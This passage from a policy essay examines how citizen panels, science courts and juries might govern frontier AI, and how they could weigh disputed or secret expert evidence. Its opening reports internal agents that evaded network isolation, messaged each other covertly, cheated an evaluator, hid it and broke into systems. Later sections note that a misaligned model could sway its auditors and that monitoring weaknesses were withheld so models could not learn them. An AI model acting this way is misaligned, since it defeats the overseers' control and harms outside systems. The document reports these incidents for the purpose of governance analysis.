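Release dates and the panel's timetable matter less if the danger comes before release. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that frontier developers now acknowledge running tens of thousands of AI agents internally to speed up their research. OpenAI's research organisation gets 5.7 days of agent work per human researcher each day. These internal systems are the most advanced, and the first loss-of-control incidents of 2026, all limited in extent, began in them.

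In one of them, agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got round network restrictions between May and July 2026. Agents in test runs that OpenAI meant to isolate passed messages to one another. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into some systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its importance until an audit in July. After OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. No release had taken place, so a panel that approved releases would have had nothing to vote on.

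Refusing a release might make this worse. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, the companies say they are working towards internal agents that can build the next generation of models on their own. A developer that lost a vote on release could still use the model for that purpose, which would expose the public to the risk without giving them benefits such as new medicines.

To cover internal use, a law could require sign-off before a developer first uses a model for its own research, or before the final large training run. Requiring sign-off earlier gives the panel more power but less evidence, since nobody can test a model before it exists. No panel could vote on every decision about a model, however. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that release is the last of potentially hundreds, including which training environments to filter and which incidents to class as minor.

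A criterion can cover unreleased models more easily if it limits each company's total risk, because an internal model's state hazard counts towards that total just as a public model's does. The regulator would still need to know which models the company was running and what they were doing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on releases, and some researchers suspect that companies may have hardly any formal procedure for decisions on internal use.

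### Dividing the work between citizens and experts

*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, an essay Xiyue posted on the EA Forum in August 2026, offers a compromise. The forum serves the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI risk. Xiyue divides AI governance into four tasks, which the incident at OpenAI can illustrate.

The first task is to decide what society values and how much risk it will accept for the sake of those values. This suits an assembly because members can take their time. In OpenAI's case, citizens could have decided in 2025 how much risk a company may impose on outsiders when testing its agents. The second task is to diagnose what went wrong in an incident. Xiyue gives this to experts because it requires speed and specialised knowledge, and because sharing the details widely could be dangerous. Working out what the agents were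 doing in OpenAI's network was clearly a job for engineers.

The third task is to respond to an emergency, with officials acting within limits that citizens had set beforehand. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading when prices fall by a fixed amount, under a rule written in calmer times. Citizens might let officials shut down a company's agents for two weeks without a court order, if they publish their reasons afterwards. They might also require a shutdown whenever an agent reaches an outside network without permission. Such a rule could have stopped the tests in May instead of July, though it would also cause some false alarms.

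The fourth option is to review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Lay people could do this well if the questions were about conduct. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking whether the decision-makers disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. The lay reviewers would judge the decision rather than its outcome, so a reasonable choice that turned out badly would remain defensible. Review can improve behaviour after a near miss, but it cannot replace control beforehand because it cannot help after an extinction.

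Xiyue's precedent for the first task fits it poorly. The French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which met in 2019 and 2020, proposed policies to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. The government had chosen that target before the convention began, whereas Xiyue's assembly would set the limit itself and leave officials to work out how to meet it. The convention does show that citizens can work through details, but the compromise would give them little of that work.

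A more serious objection is that a general rule can leave the hard judgement to whoever applies it. Suppose citizens set a yearly risk limit of one in a million, and specialists put a model's risk between one in 10 million and one in 1,000. An official could allow the model by using the lowest estimate or block it by using the highest, and claim to be following the citizens' rule either way. If the official works for a government that wants to win an AI race, the choice of estimate could matter more than the limit, and the panel's approval would make the result look more democratic than it was.

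Citizens could keep some of that judgement by making the rule more specific. They could say which end of the range counts, what baseline to use, over what period to add up the risk, and what happens when experts can't agree. They could place the burden of proof on the developer, so that a model can't be released until the highest credible estimate of its risk is under the limit. With present methods, that might block every frontier model for years. Members should know this before they vote, because in that case a limit of one in a million would be a ban in practice.

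They could also decide some cases first and draw a general rule from them, much as the general limit at Canvey Island followed from a judgement about that particular site. A panel could begin with half a dozen models, some real and some invented, each with its test results, likely benefits and range of estimates. Members would say which they would release and why, then write a rule that fits those answers. Officials could later look for the decided case that a new model most resembled, as judges do with precedents. This would leave officials less freedom than a numerical limit alone, though they would still have to use their own judgement on a model unlike any of the examples.

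A regulator could combine the two methods by using HSE's three regions. Citizens would set an upper limit, above which the regulator must refuse a model, and a lower limit, below which it may approve the model without asking them. Only a model that fell between the limits, or whose range of risk estimates crossed either one, would go to a panel drawn from the trained pool. Once estimates improve, the panel might meet a few times a year instead of 20. For now, the ranges are so wide that nearly every frontier model would go to the panel, and its members would have to choose between experts whose estimates differ by a factor of thousands.

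## How lay members can judge disputed expert evidence

When specialists disagree about a model, members of a citizen panel can't repeat the tests. They have to learn what the model does from people who understand it, many of whom the developer employs or funds. So even a panel with the final vote could depend on the developer for almost everything it knows about the model.

A trial in California in spring 2026 put nine lay people in a similar position. Elon Musk had accused OpenAI's leaders of breaking promises to keep it a non-profit. His lawyers hired the computer scientist Stuart Russell at $5,000 an hour, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). Russell was Musk's only expert witness on AI technology (eWEEK, *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case*, 2026). The judge would not let him discuss extinction or catastrophe (NTD, *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony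 on AI Extinction Scenarios*, 2026).

*US OpenAI jurors' AI concerns revealed* (Swift, 2026) describes the handwritten questions that jurors in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI sent to the court. They asked about the technology, the business and OpenAI's founders, but not about the deadline for suing. The jury decided the case on that deadline after two hours, and the judge adopted its advisory verdict, according to *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (OPB, 2026).

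The judge had good reason to keep the dangers of AI out of a dispute about a charity, but the jurors still answered a question that other people had chosen. Shari Diamond, who studies juries at Northwestern University, sees advantages in using a jury to support the legitimacy of such an outcome (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026). If she is right, a jury can add legitimacy to an answer even when it has no say in the question.

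### Witnesses, questions and tests

Whoever picks the witnesses decides which disagreements members hear about. South Australia's jurors picked most of their own witnesses, and critics on both sides still complained of bias. Excluding everyone with a stake would also exclude a lot of knowledge. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Create AI Task Force for US Courts* describes a 2026 bill that would bar the task force's outside experts from having ties to AI companies. That rule is workable for a group studying software in courtrooms, but a panel on frontier models that adopted it would lose most of the people who have built such models.

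Whoever frames the question can determine much of the answer. A developer might present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests that an assessor could sign a plain statement that deploying a system "does not pose unacceptable cyber-risk", backed by a one-page summary, which would help lay members a great deal. But the paper adds that somebody must first define "unacceptable", for example as a probability above X% of losing more than Y billion dollars. If the developer chooses X and Y, the members can judge only whether the system meets the developer's own threshold.

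The dependence on whoever runs the tests is the hardest to remove. Advocates for and against a release may have to argue from the same results, and if nobody tested whether the model behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching, cross-examination won't supply the answer. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, supports licensed private verifiers but concedes that nobody can yet say when testers have done enough to call a system safe. A panel could at least have a budget to order tests of its own. Members would hear the evidence once, decide what was missing, and meet again when an outside laboratory had the results. (Evidence that a company refuses to show them is a separate problem.)

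### Kantrowitz's science court

Letting opposing experts argue in front of a judge is an old remedy for this kind of dependence. The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz adapted it for public policy in 1967. He distrusted scientific advisory committees because their members often had settled opinions and answered to nobody. Jurs (2010), in *Science Court*, sets out his three original rules: separate the scientific part of a decision from the moral and political part, separate the judge from the advocate, and publish the result. In 1975 Kantrowitz added cross-examination. The following year he chaired a White House task force that turned the idea into a procedure:

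1. The court invites interested groups to apply to argue each side, and selects a "case manager" for each, much as a government agency selects a contractor.
2. It appoints judges who are established scientists in neighbouring fields, so that they can follow the evidence but have not already taken a side.
3. Each case manager submits a list of factual claims. The judges make sure that none of them expresses a preference about policy.
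4. Each case manager accepts or challenges the other's claims.
5. The two sides argue the challenged claims in public and cross-examine each other.
6. The court publishes the claims that both sides accept and its opinion on each of the others. Where nobody knows enough, it says so and suggests research.

*Proposed Science Court* explains that the judges would not recommend a policy and that their findings would be valid only until new evidence arose. For a frontier model, the claim "this model is safe enough to release" would fail at the third step. The claim "with this model's help, people with no training in biology complete more steps of growing a virus than they do with a search engine" would pass, and the other side could challenge it.

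More than 250 people came to discuss the plan at Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976. Critics there and in print warned that it could become a supreme court of science that would silence minority views. The sociologist Allan Mazur, who sat on the task force, recalls in *The Science Court* (Mazur, 1993) that the anthropologist Margaret Mead was the plan's most famous critic when she arrived but ended up endorsing a trial run. By January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had also endorsed one. Then Jimmy Carter replaced Gerald Ford as president, and his administration had other priorities.

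### The power line in Minnesota

The science court's best chance of a real test came in Minnesota, where farmers objected to a 400-kilovolt line that two electricity co-operatives were building from North Dakota across the west of the state. Governor Rudy Perpich suggested a science court in early 1977. A mediator spent months negotiating with both sides, but they never agreed to hold one. MNopedia's *Power Line Controversy* reports that in January 1978 Perpich made 175 state troopers available to control the protests, and that opponents shot out at least 9,500 insulators and toppled 16 towers over the next few years. The line still began operating in August 1979.

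Kantrowitz blamed the timing, because the two sides were already entrenched when Perpich stepped in. Banks (1980), in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, partly agrees. He concludes that a science court could help when scientists disagree about a narrow regulatory question, but not once the dispute has become public, as the dispute over frontier AI already has.

A better explanation may be that the farmers' main complaint wasn't scientific. They worried about health, but History News Network's *Powerline Politics in the 1970s and Today* argues that they cared mostly about land, which the state let the co-operatives use against the owners' will. Paul Wellstone, a political scientist who advised the protesters, told the broadcaster Studs Terkel in a WFMT interview that at first they "didn't talk so much about health and safety". The health claims later proved false, but even if a science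 court had found this in 1977, the towers would still have crossed the fields diagonally. Similarly, a ruling on a model's test scores might not sway people who object to a few companies risking everyone's lives.

Mazur also noticed that in the small trials he and Kantrowitz ran at universities, the side that was losing the policy fight always wanted a hearing, and the winning side had to be pushed into one. The farmers fit this pattern, since their newsletter called for a science court in December 1977, three months after they lost in the state's supreme court. A developer that can already release its models has little to gain from a hearing, so a law would have to compel it to take part.

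### Whether facts come apart from values

The main intellectual objection to the science court was that its third step is impossible. Barry Casper, a physicist who worked with Wellstone and the farmers, argued that choosing which factual questions matter already depends on political values. Richard Talbott, another critic, saw a contradiction in choosing judges, because anyone competent to settle a technical dispute has probably formed a firm opinion about it.

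Mazur calls the objection about values a red herring, and has some evidence for this. In a trial at Syracuse University, he asked two scientists who thought power lines were dangerous to list their factual claims. Their opponents called the claims vague and untestable. The two scientists revised the list, and their opponents thought it was much better. The two camps had testified at the same hearings for three years without communicating directly, and one discovered it had misunderstood the other's position. By the end of Mazur's trials, only a few factual disagreements remained, which nobody could resolve because the data did not exist.

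Mazur shows that people can state a factual claim without mentioning policy, but this doesn't answer Casper's point about which claims they choose to state. Suppose one case manager asks whether a model helps a novice more than last year's models did, and the other asks whether it helps more than having no AI. Both questions are factual and could have different true answers, but choosing one as the basis for a decision is a judgement about which risks society has already accepted. So it seems sensible for the panel to help choose the questions and for specialists to answer them.

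Mazur concluded from his trials that the science court didn't need judges. If the remaining disagreements always come down to missing data, expert judges can only report that nobody knows, and the useful product is the two lists of agreed and disputed claims. But somebody still has to decide what to do without the data. For a frontier model, that means deciding whether the developer must prove the model safe or its critics must prove it dangerous, and scientists have no special authority on that question.

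### Replacing the scientists with citizens

The political scientist Zeynep Pamuk has proposed a science court in which a randomly selected citizen jury makes the decision. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), she rejects Kantrowitz's division between facts and values and criticises his court as elitist. Her court would take up a policy choice with two clear sides, such as strict or looser lockdowns in a pandemic. Scientists on each side would defend their view and question each other to bring out the uncertainties, and the jury would then choose one of the two positions.

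Pamuk's main argument is that scientists should not keep their disagreements private. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, American officials unanimously told the public that masks did not help, while scientists privately debated the evidence. When the advice changed in April 2020, many people didn't trust it. Pamuk admits that seeing scientists argue may also lower trust in them, but it shows people how far the disagreement extends. An audience would see, for instance, that neither side thought vaccines were hugely dangerous.

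A physicist judging a dispute about radiation can check a calculation, but a lay member mostly has to rely on indirect signs, such as whether a witness answers the question, what the other side concedes and who is paying the witness. Pamuk accepts that her proposed court would need a more scientifically literate public, though not one with doctorates. Her rule that the jury must pick one of two positions also suits AI poorly, because the best decision might be to release a model to a thousand users and review it after three months.

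Recent proposals for AI borrow parts of this design. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that the AI research conference NeurIPS do for AI roughly what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate change, but concedes that most AI researchers have never worked on building a consensus. An essay in Lawfare proposes courts inside AI companies, but they would interpret the rules that models follow, not judge disputed evidence of risk. The University of Minnesota's *Science Court Mission* describes a version with lay judges, in which students spend a semester on a controversial case. One team checks the facts, and another then uses those facts to argue both sides before a citizen jury. It is a teaching exercise, but an AI panel could copy the arrangement.

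### How juries cope with experts who disagree

Trial juries have judged conflicting experts for centuries. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges in 3,576 criminal trials how they would have decided the case. Judge and jury agreed 78% of the time, and they disagreed no more often when the judge considered the evidence difficult. This suggests that jurors don't resort to guessing when the evidence is difficult, though it doesn't show that they were right, since judges can also misunderstand expert evidence.

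Diamond, Neil Vidmar and their colleagues filmed the deliberations in 50 civil trials in Arizona, where jurors may put written questions to witnesses. The jurors asked more than 800 questions. They compared what the experts had said, and were wary of witnesses who seemed to be saying whatever their side had paid for. Valerie Hans and colleagues showed a mock robbery trial, in which two experts disagreed about what DNA from a hair proved, to 480 people from a jury pool, who formed 60 juries of eight. Most jurors understood the main points, though some made mistakes with the statistics, and their understanding improved after they discussed the case.

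Other experiments found weaknesses in how jurors judge expert evidence. In 1996 Joel Cooper and colleagues varied how complicated an expert's testimony was in a mock trial about exposure to industrial chemicals. When the testimony was simple, the expert's credentials made little difference. When it was full of jargon, jurors found the expert with stronger credentials more persuasive. Bradley McAuliff, Margaret Bull Kovera and Gabriel Nunez tested whether jurors could spot flaws in a study. Jurors marked the study down when it lacked a control group, but not when the experimenter knew what result to hope for. A developer's evaluation of its own model has a similar flaw.

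Opposing experts do not reliably help lay members judge evidence. Levett and Kovera found in 2008 that hearing a second expert criticise the first made mock jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general, but no better at telling a sound study from a flawed one. If that carries over to AI, a developer with good evidence could lose as much from a hearing as one with bad evidence. A developer with bad evidence might gain by hiring someone to attack a sound test, because doubt about every test makes it harder for critics to prove anything.

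A panel should have some advantages over a jury, because its members can meet for weeks, request particular witnesses and take notes home. But it also faces harder material, since a jury usually has to decide what caused one past injury, while a panel on AI has to judge something that has not happened.

### Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review

Oregon has tested lay panels on questions closer to policy. In its Citizens' Initiative Review, 20 to 24 randomly selected voters, balanced to resemble the electorate, study a proposal before it goes to a statewide vote. Over several days, they question campaigners for and against it, as well as independent experts. They then write a one-page statement of key findings and the best arguments on each side, which the state prints in the pamphlet it sends to voters. The legislature made the process permanent in 2011, but it depends on outside funding,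 which has run out.

John Gastil and Katherine Knobloch, who evaluated the first panels in 2010, found that members weighed the evidence carefully and wrote largely accurate statements. On one panel, 21 of the 24 members opposed Measure 73, which proposed long minimum sentences for repeat sex offenders and drunk drivers. In an online experiment, about two-thirds of voters who had not seen the panel's statement supported the measure, compared with about 40% of those who had read it. The measure still passed with 57% of the vote, partly because many voters never read the statement.

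In later experiments, reading a panel's statement improved voters' knowledge of the measures, even when the facts were awkward for their own party. That is encouraging for Lafont's idea that panels should help the public make up its own mind. But a sentencing law is much easier to understand than a safety evaluation, and the campaigners on each side could read the whole measure.

### Advocates or a neutral briefing

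Most citizen panels rely on a balanced briefing written by staff and checked by advisers with different views. This spares members the showmanship of a trial, and nobody has to exaggerate to win. But members get a single document, and they can mistake a compromise between the advisers for settled fact.

A briefing can also be too cautious to help. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) was in effect a neutral briefing for governments, with contributions from 75 experts with a range of views. It often took no confident position because scientists had not reached a consensus. That was honest, but a member who has to vote would also want to know why the experts disagreed and what evidence would change their minds, and advocates are good at revealing both.

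Advocates can make weak evidence look stronger than it is. In a 1973 experiment, Allan Lind, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker had law students gather facts for a dispute. Students who represented the side with the weaker case searched harder than those working for a neutral investigator, so the evidence they presented looked more evenly balanced than the facts were. Even if 95 out of 100 specialists agreed on whether a model was safe, a hearing with one advocate on each side would make both views look equally likely to be right. Organisers could reduce this problem by showing members the results of an anonymous survey of specialists that neither advocate controls.

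American judges may appoint neutral experts but seldom do. Joe Cecil, who has studied the practice for the federal courts, says in CancerNetwork's *Judges Urged to Appoint Their Own Expert Witnesses* that in 1990 he found far more articles calling for such experts than cases that used them. Judges worry about taking control from the lawyers and intruding on the jury's job. At a Manhattan Institute event, the writer Peter Huber compared a court looking for a perfectly objective scientist to Diogenes wandering the streets. Once appointed, neutral experts carry great weight. Cecil and Thomas Willging found that the outcome matched the expert's advice in nearly every case that had one.

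The litigation over silicone breast implants in the 1990s combined the two approaches. A federal judge appointed a panel of four scientists to review claims that implants caused disease. Business Insurance's *Judge Convenes Medical Panel to Assess Breast Implant Claims* (1997) explains that both sides could cross-examine the scientists on video and still call their own experts at trial. The scientists reported in 1998 that they found no good evidence of a link. It later emerged that one of them had financial dealings with a manufacturer while serving, but the judge kept him on. Because the lawyers could question the scientists, neither side had to take the panel's neutrality on trust.

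A panel on AI could work in much the same way. Case managers for and against a release would first produce Mazur's two lists, and neutral staff would write the briefing from the claims that both accept. Members would spend the hearings on the disputed claims, and either side could question independent specialists. Public money or a levy like Sweden's would have to pay for the critics' case manager, because otherwise the developer would be far better prepared.

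### When a machine writes the briefing

Landemore wants AI systems to summarise public opinion and facilitate discussion, and organisers short of time will be tempted to let them write the briefings too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution. It compares AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

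The human opponents included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. The AI models still changed people's minds more than the debaters did. Hackenburg and colleagues then used the AI that had beaten the debaters to coach 43 of them. The researchers also tested an AI that had to write as briefly and slowly as a person.

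| Persuader | Words per reply | Average wait for a reply | Shift in opinion compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points less |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points less |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points less |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | – |

Slowing the AI down removed its advantage over the coached debaters. It also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12, and across all the groups the number of claims closely tracked how much opinions changed. False claims seemed to persuade people about as well as true ones. Participants could hardly tell them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

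The results of these experiments undermine a common defence of AI-written briefings, that sensible people will notice if something is wrong. Somebody has to check each claim before members read it, and the opposing case manager has the strongest motive to do so. The results don't show that every AI-written briefing is propaganda. The models were instructed to persuade and nobody argued back, whereas a panel would hear both sides and its members would talk to one another.

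The experiments also suggest limiting the number of claims each side may make. If each side may make only a dozen, a developer can't win by supplying three times as many as its critics can answer. The AI could still do harm, because even the slowed version moved opinion by nearly 10 points more than a chat on a neutral subject did. On a panel that would otherwise split 55 to 45 against a release, changing the minds of six members would reverse the result.

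A panel also has to vote while the persuasive effect is fresh. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A panel that approved a model in the week of the hearings might no longer support its decision months later. Members who set a general risk limit could vote again after a few months, before the limit took effect, but a developer waiting to release a model would resist such a delay.

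Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build persuasive models could gain influence by deciding which positions those models argue for. On a panel about frontier AI, one of those companies would be a party to the case. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that a misaligned model could sway its auditors. Members may well ask to question the model under review. It would be safer for them to send written questions and read the answers together, with a critic's comments alongside, than for each to chat with it alone.

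### The prediction that panels will defer

A sceptic might say none of this matters, because lay people who spend a few months on a technical subject will end up repeating what most experts already think. On this view, a panel on AI would recommend continuing at about the present pace with somewhat more regulation, and officials could have saved the money by asking the experts directly.

Lay panels don't always follow official advice. In South Australia, two-thirds of the jurors rejected what the Royal Commission had recommended. But we can't tell from one jury how often panels resist, and these jurors also heard from prominent critics of the plan, so some may have deferred to different experts.

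Research on juries suggests when a panel is likely to defer to experts. Jurors in Cooper's study relied on credentials when they couldn't follow the testimony, and even judges nearly always agreed with experts they had appointed. A panel will probably follow a single authoritative source that uses technical language, but if it hears specialists disagree in plain words, it has to find some other basis for its decision. On AI, a panel told to "defer to the experts" would also have to choose which ones, because their estimates of extinction risk are so far apart.

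Deference also cancels the main statistical advantage of a large group. Suppose each of 101 members has a 60% chance of answering a factual question correctly. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out this effect in 1785. If they all follow the same witness, who also has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right only 60% of the time, and adding members makes no difference. Real members share the same briefing and talk to one another, so they fall somewhere between these two cases.

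Some deference is sensible, though. Members use the experts properly when they accept the testers' estimate of *p* and then decide for themselves whether that risk is worth taking. But members may also adopt the experts' view of what is worth risking, perhaps without noticing, because the same witness explained both in the same talk. Organisers could have witnesses give factual evidence first and state their opinion on release only in a separate session, after members have written down their own.

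Organisers could also measure how far a panel defers to specialists. They could divide 100 members into four groups and give every group the same agreed facts. Each group would hear a different set of independent specialists, drawn by lot from a pool that both case managers had accepted. If the groups reached similar verdicts, the choice of specialists probably mattered little. If two groups voted heavily for release and two heavily against, the panel's overall majority would depend mostly on which specialists each group heard.

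## Secret and proprietary evidence before lay decision-makers

Specialists can help a panel only with evidence they are free to discuss, and much of the evidence about a frontier model is confidential. Members asked to approve a release might want the results of testing the model on biological weapons, the software flaws it has found, records of how staff monitor it inside the company, and details of its training. If officials argued that a delay would help China, members would also want to see the intelligence behind that claim.

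There are good reasons to keep each of these secret. Full results from a weapons test could show an attacker where the model is most useful. A software flaw is dangerous until its maker has fixed it. Rivals could copy a training method, and intelligence about a foreign laboratory can expose whoever supplied it. A newer reason is to keep information away from future models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's latest account of its risks, Anthropic omitted specific weaknesses in its monitoring from the public version to keep them out of search indexes and training data. A model trained on such a description might learn how to avoid detection.

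Some of these secrets need protection only for a limited time. An unpatched flaw may need only weeks of secrecy and a training method perhaps a year or two, so a panel could publish some of its reasons after a delay. Details useful for a weapon could stay dangerous for decades.

Members often need only a test's result. They could learn that novices using the model completed twice as many steps of a dangerous task without learning what the steps were. But somebody has to know the steps to judge whether the test was any good, and courts have faced this problem for decades.

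### Classified evidence in American trials

In the 1970s, American defendants who knew government secrets could threaten to reveal them in court unless prosecutors dropped the charges, a tactic called graymail. Congress responded with the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, which makes the judge and lawyers settle what the jury will see before the trial starts:

1. The judge orders the defence not to disclose any classified material it receives.
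2. Before handing over documents, prosecutors may ask the judge to let them delete passages, supply a summary, or admit the facts that the documents would tend to prove. They can make this request without the defence present.
3. The defence gives written notice of any classified information it expects to reveal at trial.
4. The judge decides which of those items are relevant and admissible, at a private hearing if the Attorney General asks for one.
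5. For each admissible item, prosecutors may offer a summary or an admission instead. The judge must accept it if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense".
6. If the judge rejects the substitute, the Attorney General can still forbid disclosure. The judge then normally dismisses the charges, but can take a smaller step, such as dropping some of them or striking a witness's testimony.

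The last step ended the case against Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief in Costa Rica accused of lying about secret aid to Nicaraguan rebels. The judge ruled that Fernandez needed certain classified facts for his defence, the Attorney General refused to release them, and the judge dismissed the case in 1989.

The security rules that the Chief Justice issued under the Act in 1981 let jurors read any classified evidence the judge has admitted, without a security clearance or background investigation. After the verdict, the judge can caution them not to reveal it. But jurors have no say in what evidence they see. Government agencies decide what is classified, and the judge decides whether a substitute, such as a summary, is fair. The jury may never know what a summary left out.

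A panel on AI could borrow the rule that withholding evidence counts against whoever withholds it. If a developer would not show members the evidence for a safeguard, or an adequate substitute, members would have to treat the safeguard as unproven. The test for a fair substitute would be harder to copy. Fernandez already knew the secrets in his case and could explain what a summary omitted, but panel members would know only what the developer had told them. Someone who had read the original evidence would have to compare it with the substitute for them.

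American judges have also developed the silent witness rule, under which jurors see the secret but the public does not. The witness, judge, lawyers and jurors all have copies of the document. A lawyer might ask whether the third line on page four is accurate, and the witness says yes while everyone reads the line silently. Jurors learn more this way than from a summary, but testimony in code is hard to follow and tells the public almost nothing. In 2007 a federal judge refused to let prosecutors use the method for much of the trial of two former pro-Israel lobbyists, because it would effectively have closed the trial to the public. Prosecutors dropped the case two years later.

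The method went wrong in another way in the trial of Ahmed Omar Abu Ali, whom a jury convicted in 2005 of plotting with al-Qaeda. Jurors read some classified documents in full, but Abu Ali saw only redacted copies. An appeals court held in 2008 that he had a right to see the same version as the jury, but upheld his conviction because the other evidence was strong. By the same principle, a developer should not be able to show a panel secret evidence that nobody arguing against the release has read.

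### Trade secrets in front of a jury

Trade secrets are easier to handle, because a judge can keep them from competitors and the public without keeping them from jurors. Before a civil trial, the judge issues a protective order that sets out who may read which documents. The most sensitive ones usually go only to each side's outside lawyers and experts, and not to the rival company's own staff. During the trial, the judge can seal exhibits and clear the public gallery. In 2018, when Waymo accused Uber of stealing technology for self-driving cars, jurors stayed in their seats for confidential testimony while reporters had to leave. (The companies settled before the jury could reach a verdict.)

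A developer could show panel members its training methods under a similar order, so commercial confidentiality alone is a weak reason to keep evidence from them. The danger would be greater with a permanent panel, which might learn the plans of every frontier developer, whereas Waymo's jurors heard one dispute between two companies. A panel member who knew an unpublished result could also profit by trading shares.

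### Closed hearings in Britain

British courts sometimes keep evidence from one of the parties as well as from the public. In 1997 Parliament set up a commission, with special advocates, to hear deportation appeals involving national security. A special advocate is a security-cleared barrister who reads the secret evidence, argues that the government should disclose more of it, and challenges the rest in a closed hearing on behalf of the appellant, who cannot attend. Once the advocate has read the material, the two can generally discuss the case only with the court's permission. An appellant with an innocent explanation for a meeting may therefore never offer it, because they don't know the meeting is part of the case against them.

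The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, partly addressed this in 2009. It ruled that terrorism suspects under control orders, which restricted where they could go and whom they could meet, must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocates useful instructions. In 2011, special advocates still told the government that closed hearings were "inherently unfair". That year Lord Kerr, a Supreme Court judge, warned that evidence "insulated from challenge may positively mislead".

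Judges decide those cases without juries, but jurors have also heard secret evidence. Erol Incedal, a law student in London, went on trial in 2014 accused of preparing for terrorism. Prosecutors had wanted to keep the whole trial secret, including his name. The Court of Appeal opened limited parts and let up to ten journalists attend most of the rest, on condition that they reported nothing and left their notes locked up at the court. Incedal and the jurors heard the closed evidence, and the judge forbade the jurors to reveal it.

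The first jury convicted Incedal of possessing a bomb-making document but could not agree on the main charge. A second jury acquitted him of that charge in 2015. The following year, the Court of Appeal refused to lift the restrictions, so the public still can't judge whether either jury was right. If a panel approved a frontier model on secret evidence, the people exposed to the risk couldn't judge whether the panel was right either.

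British jurors do not hold security clearances either. But when part of a national security trial will be held in secret, the Attorney General can authorise police and the security services to check potential jurors, and prosecutors can ask for a person to stand aside. This gives the state some influence over who hears its secrets, which would be a more serious problem for a panel meant to mirror the public.

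Ministers have also tried to hold inquests (official inquiries into deaths) without a jury. The Labour government's Counter-Terrorism Bill of 2008 would have let the home secretary order this on grounds that included national security. The government dropped the plan that October, brought back a version in a bill of January 2009, and dropped that too in May for lack of support in Parliament. It could still replace an inquest with a public inquiry led by a judge.

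It did this for Azelle Rodney, whom police shot dead in London in 2005. The coroner could not hold a full inquest because surveillance law had forced large redactions in officers' statements. In 2013, a retired judge with access to the secret material concluded that the shooting had no lawful justification. Rodney's family had waited eight years for this finding against the state, and no lay person took part in the decision.

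### What Anthropic's redactions concealed

Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, and three METR researchers reviewed one section using the fuller internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

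A summary can lead a panel to the right verdict for a reason that may not hold for later models. A panel with only the public version might also have concluded that the risk was low, but its members might have thought so because they expected the monitoring to catch a misbehaving model. They could then have carried that confidence over to the next model. If the low risk depends mostly on limited capabilities, it may not last once the models improve.

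Readers also could not always tell which claims the redactions weakened. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten controls that protect the company's model weights from theft, but withholds caveats on six of them without identifying which six. If a member relied on two particular controls, the chance that neither had a hidden caveat would be only about 13% (4/10 × 3/9).

Anthropic had one of its own models check its redactions before publication. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude Mythos 5 had access to internal messages, documents and code, and spent 24 minutes looking for anything the draft misrepresented, omitted or redacted too heavily. Its review began with a note about the conflict of interest. Outsiders still have to take a good deal on trust. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed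 how much the company had revealed, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", but found several of its claims hard to evaluate from outside.

The gap was wider in a separate study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This was partly for safety, since faster rivals would leave everyone less time to make models safe, but it also protects Anthropic's lead. METR could publish its broad conclusions about risk and state which findings depended on hidden evidence, but some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

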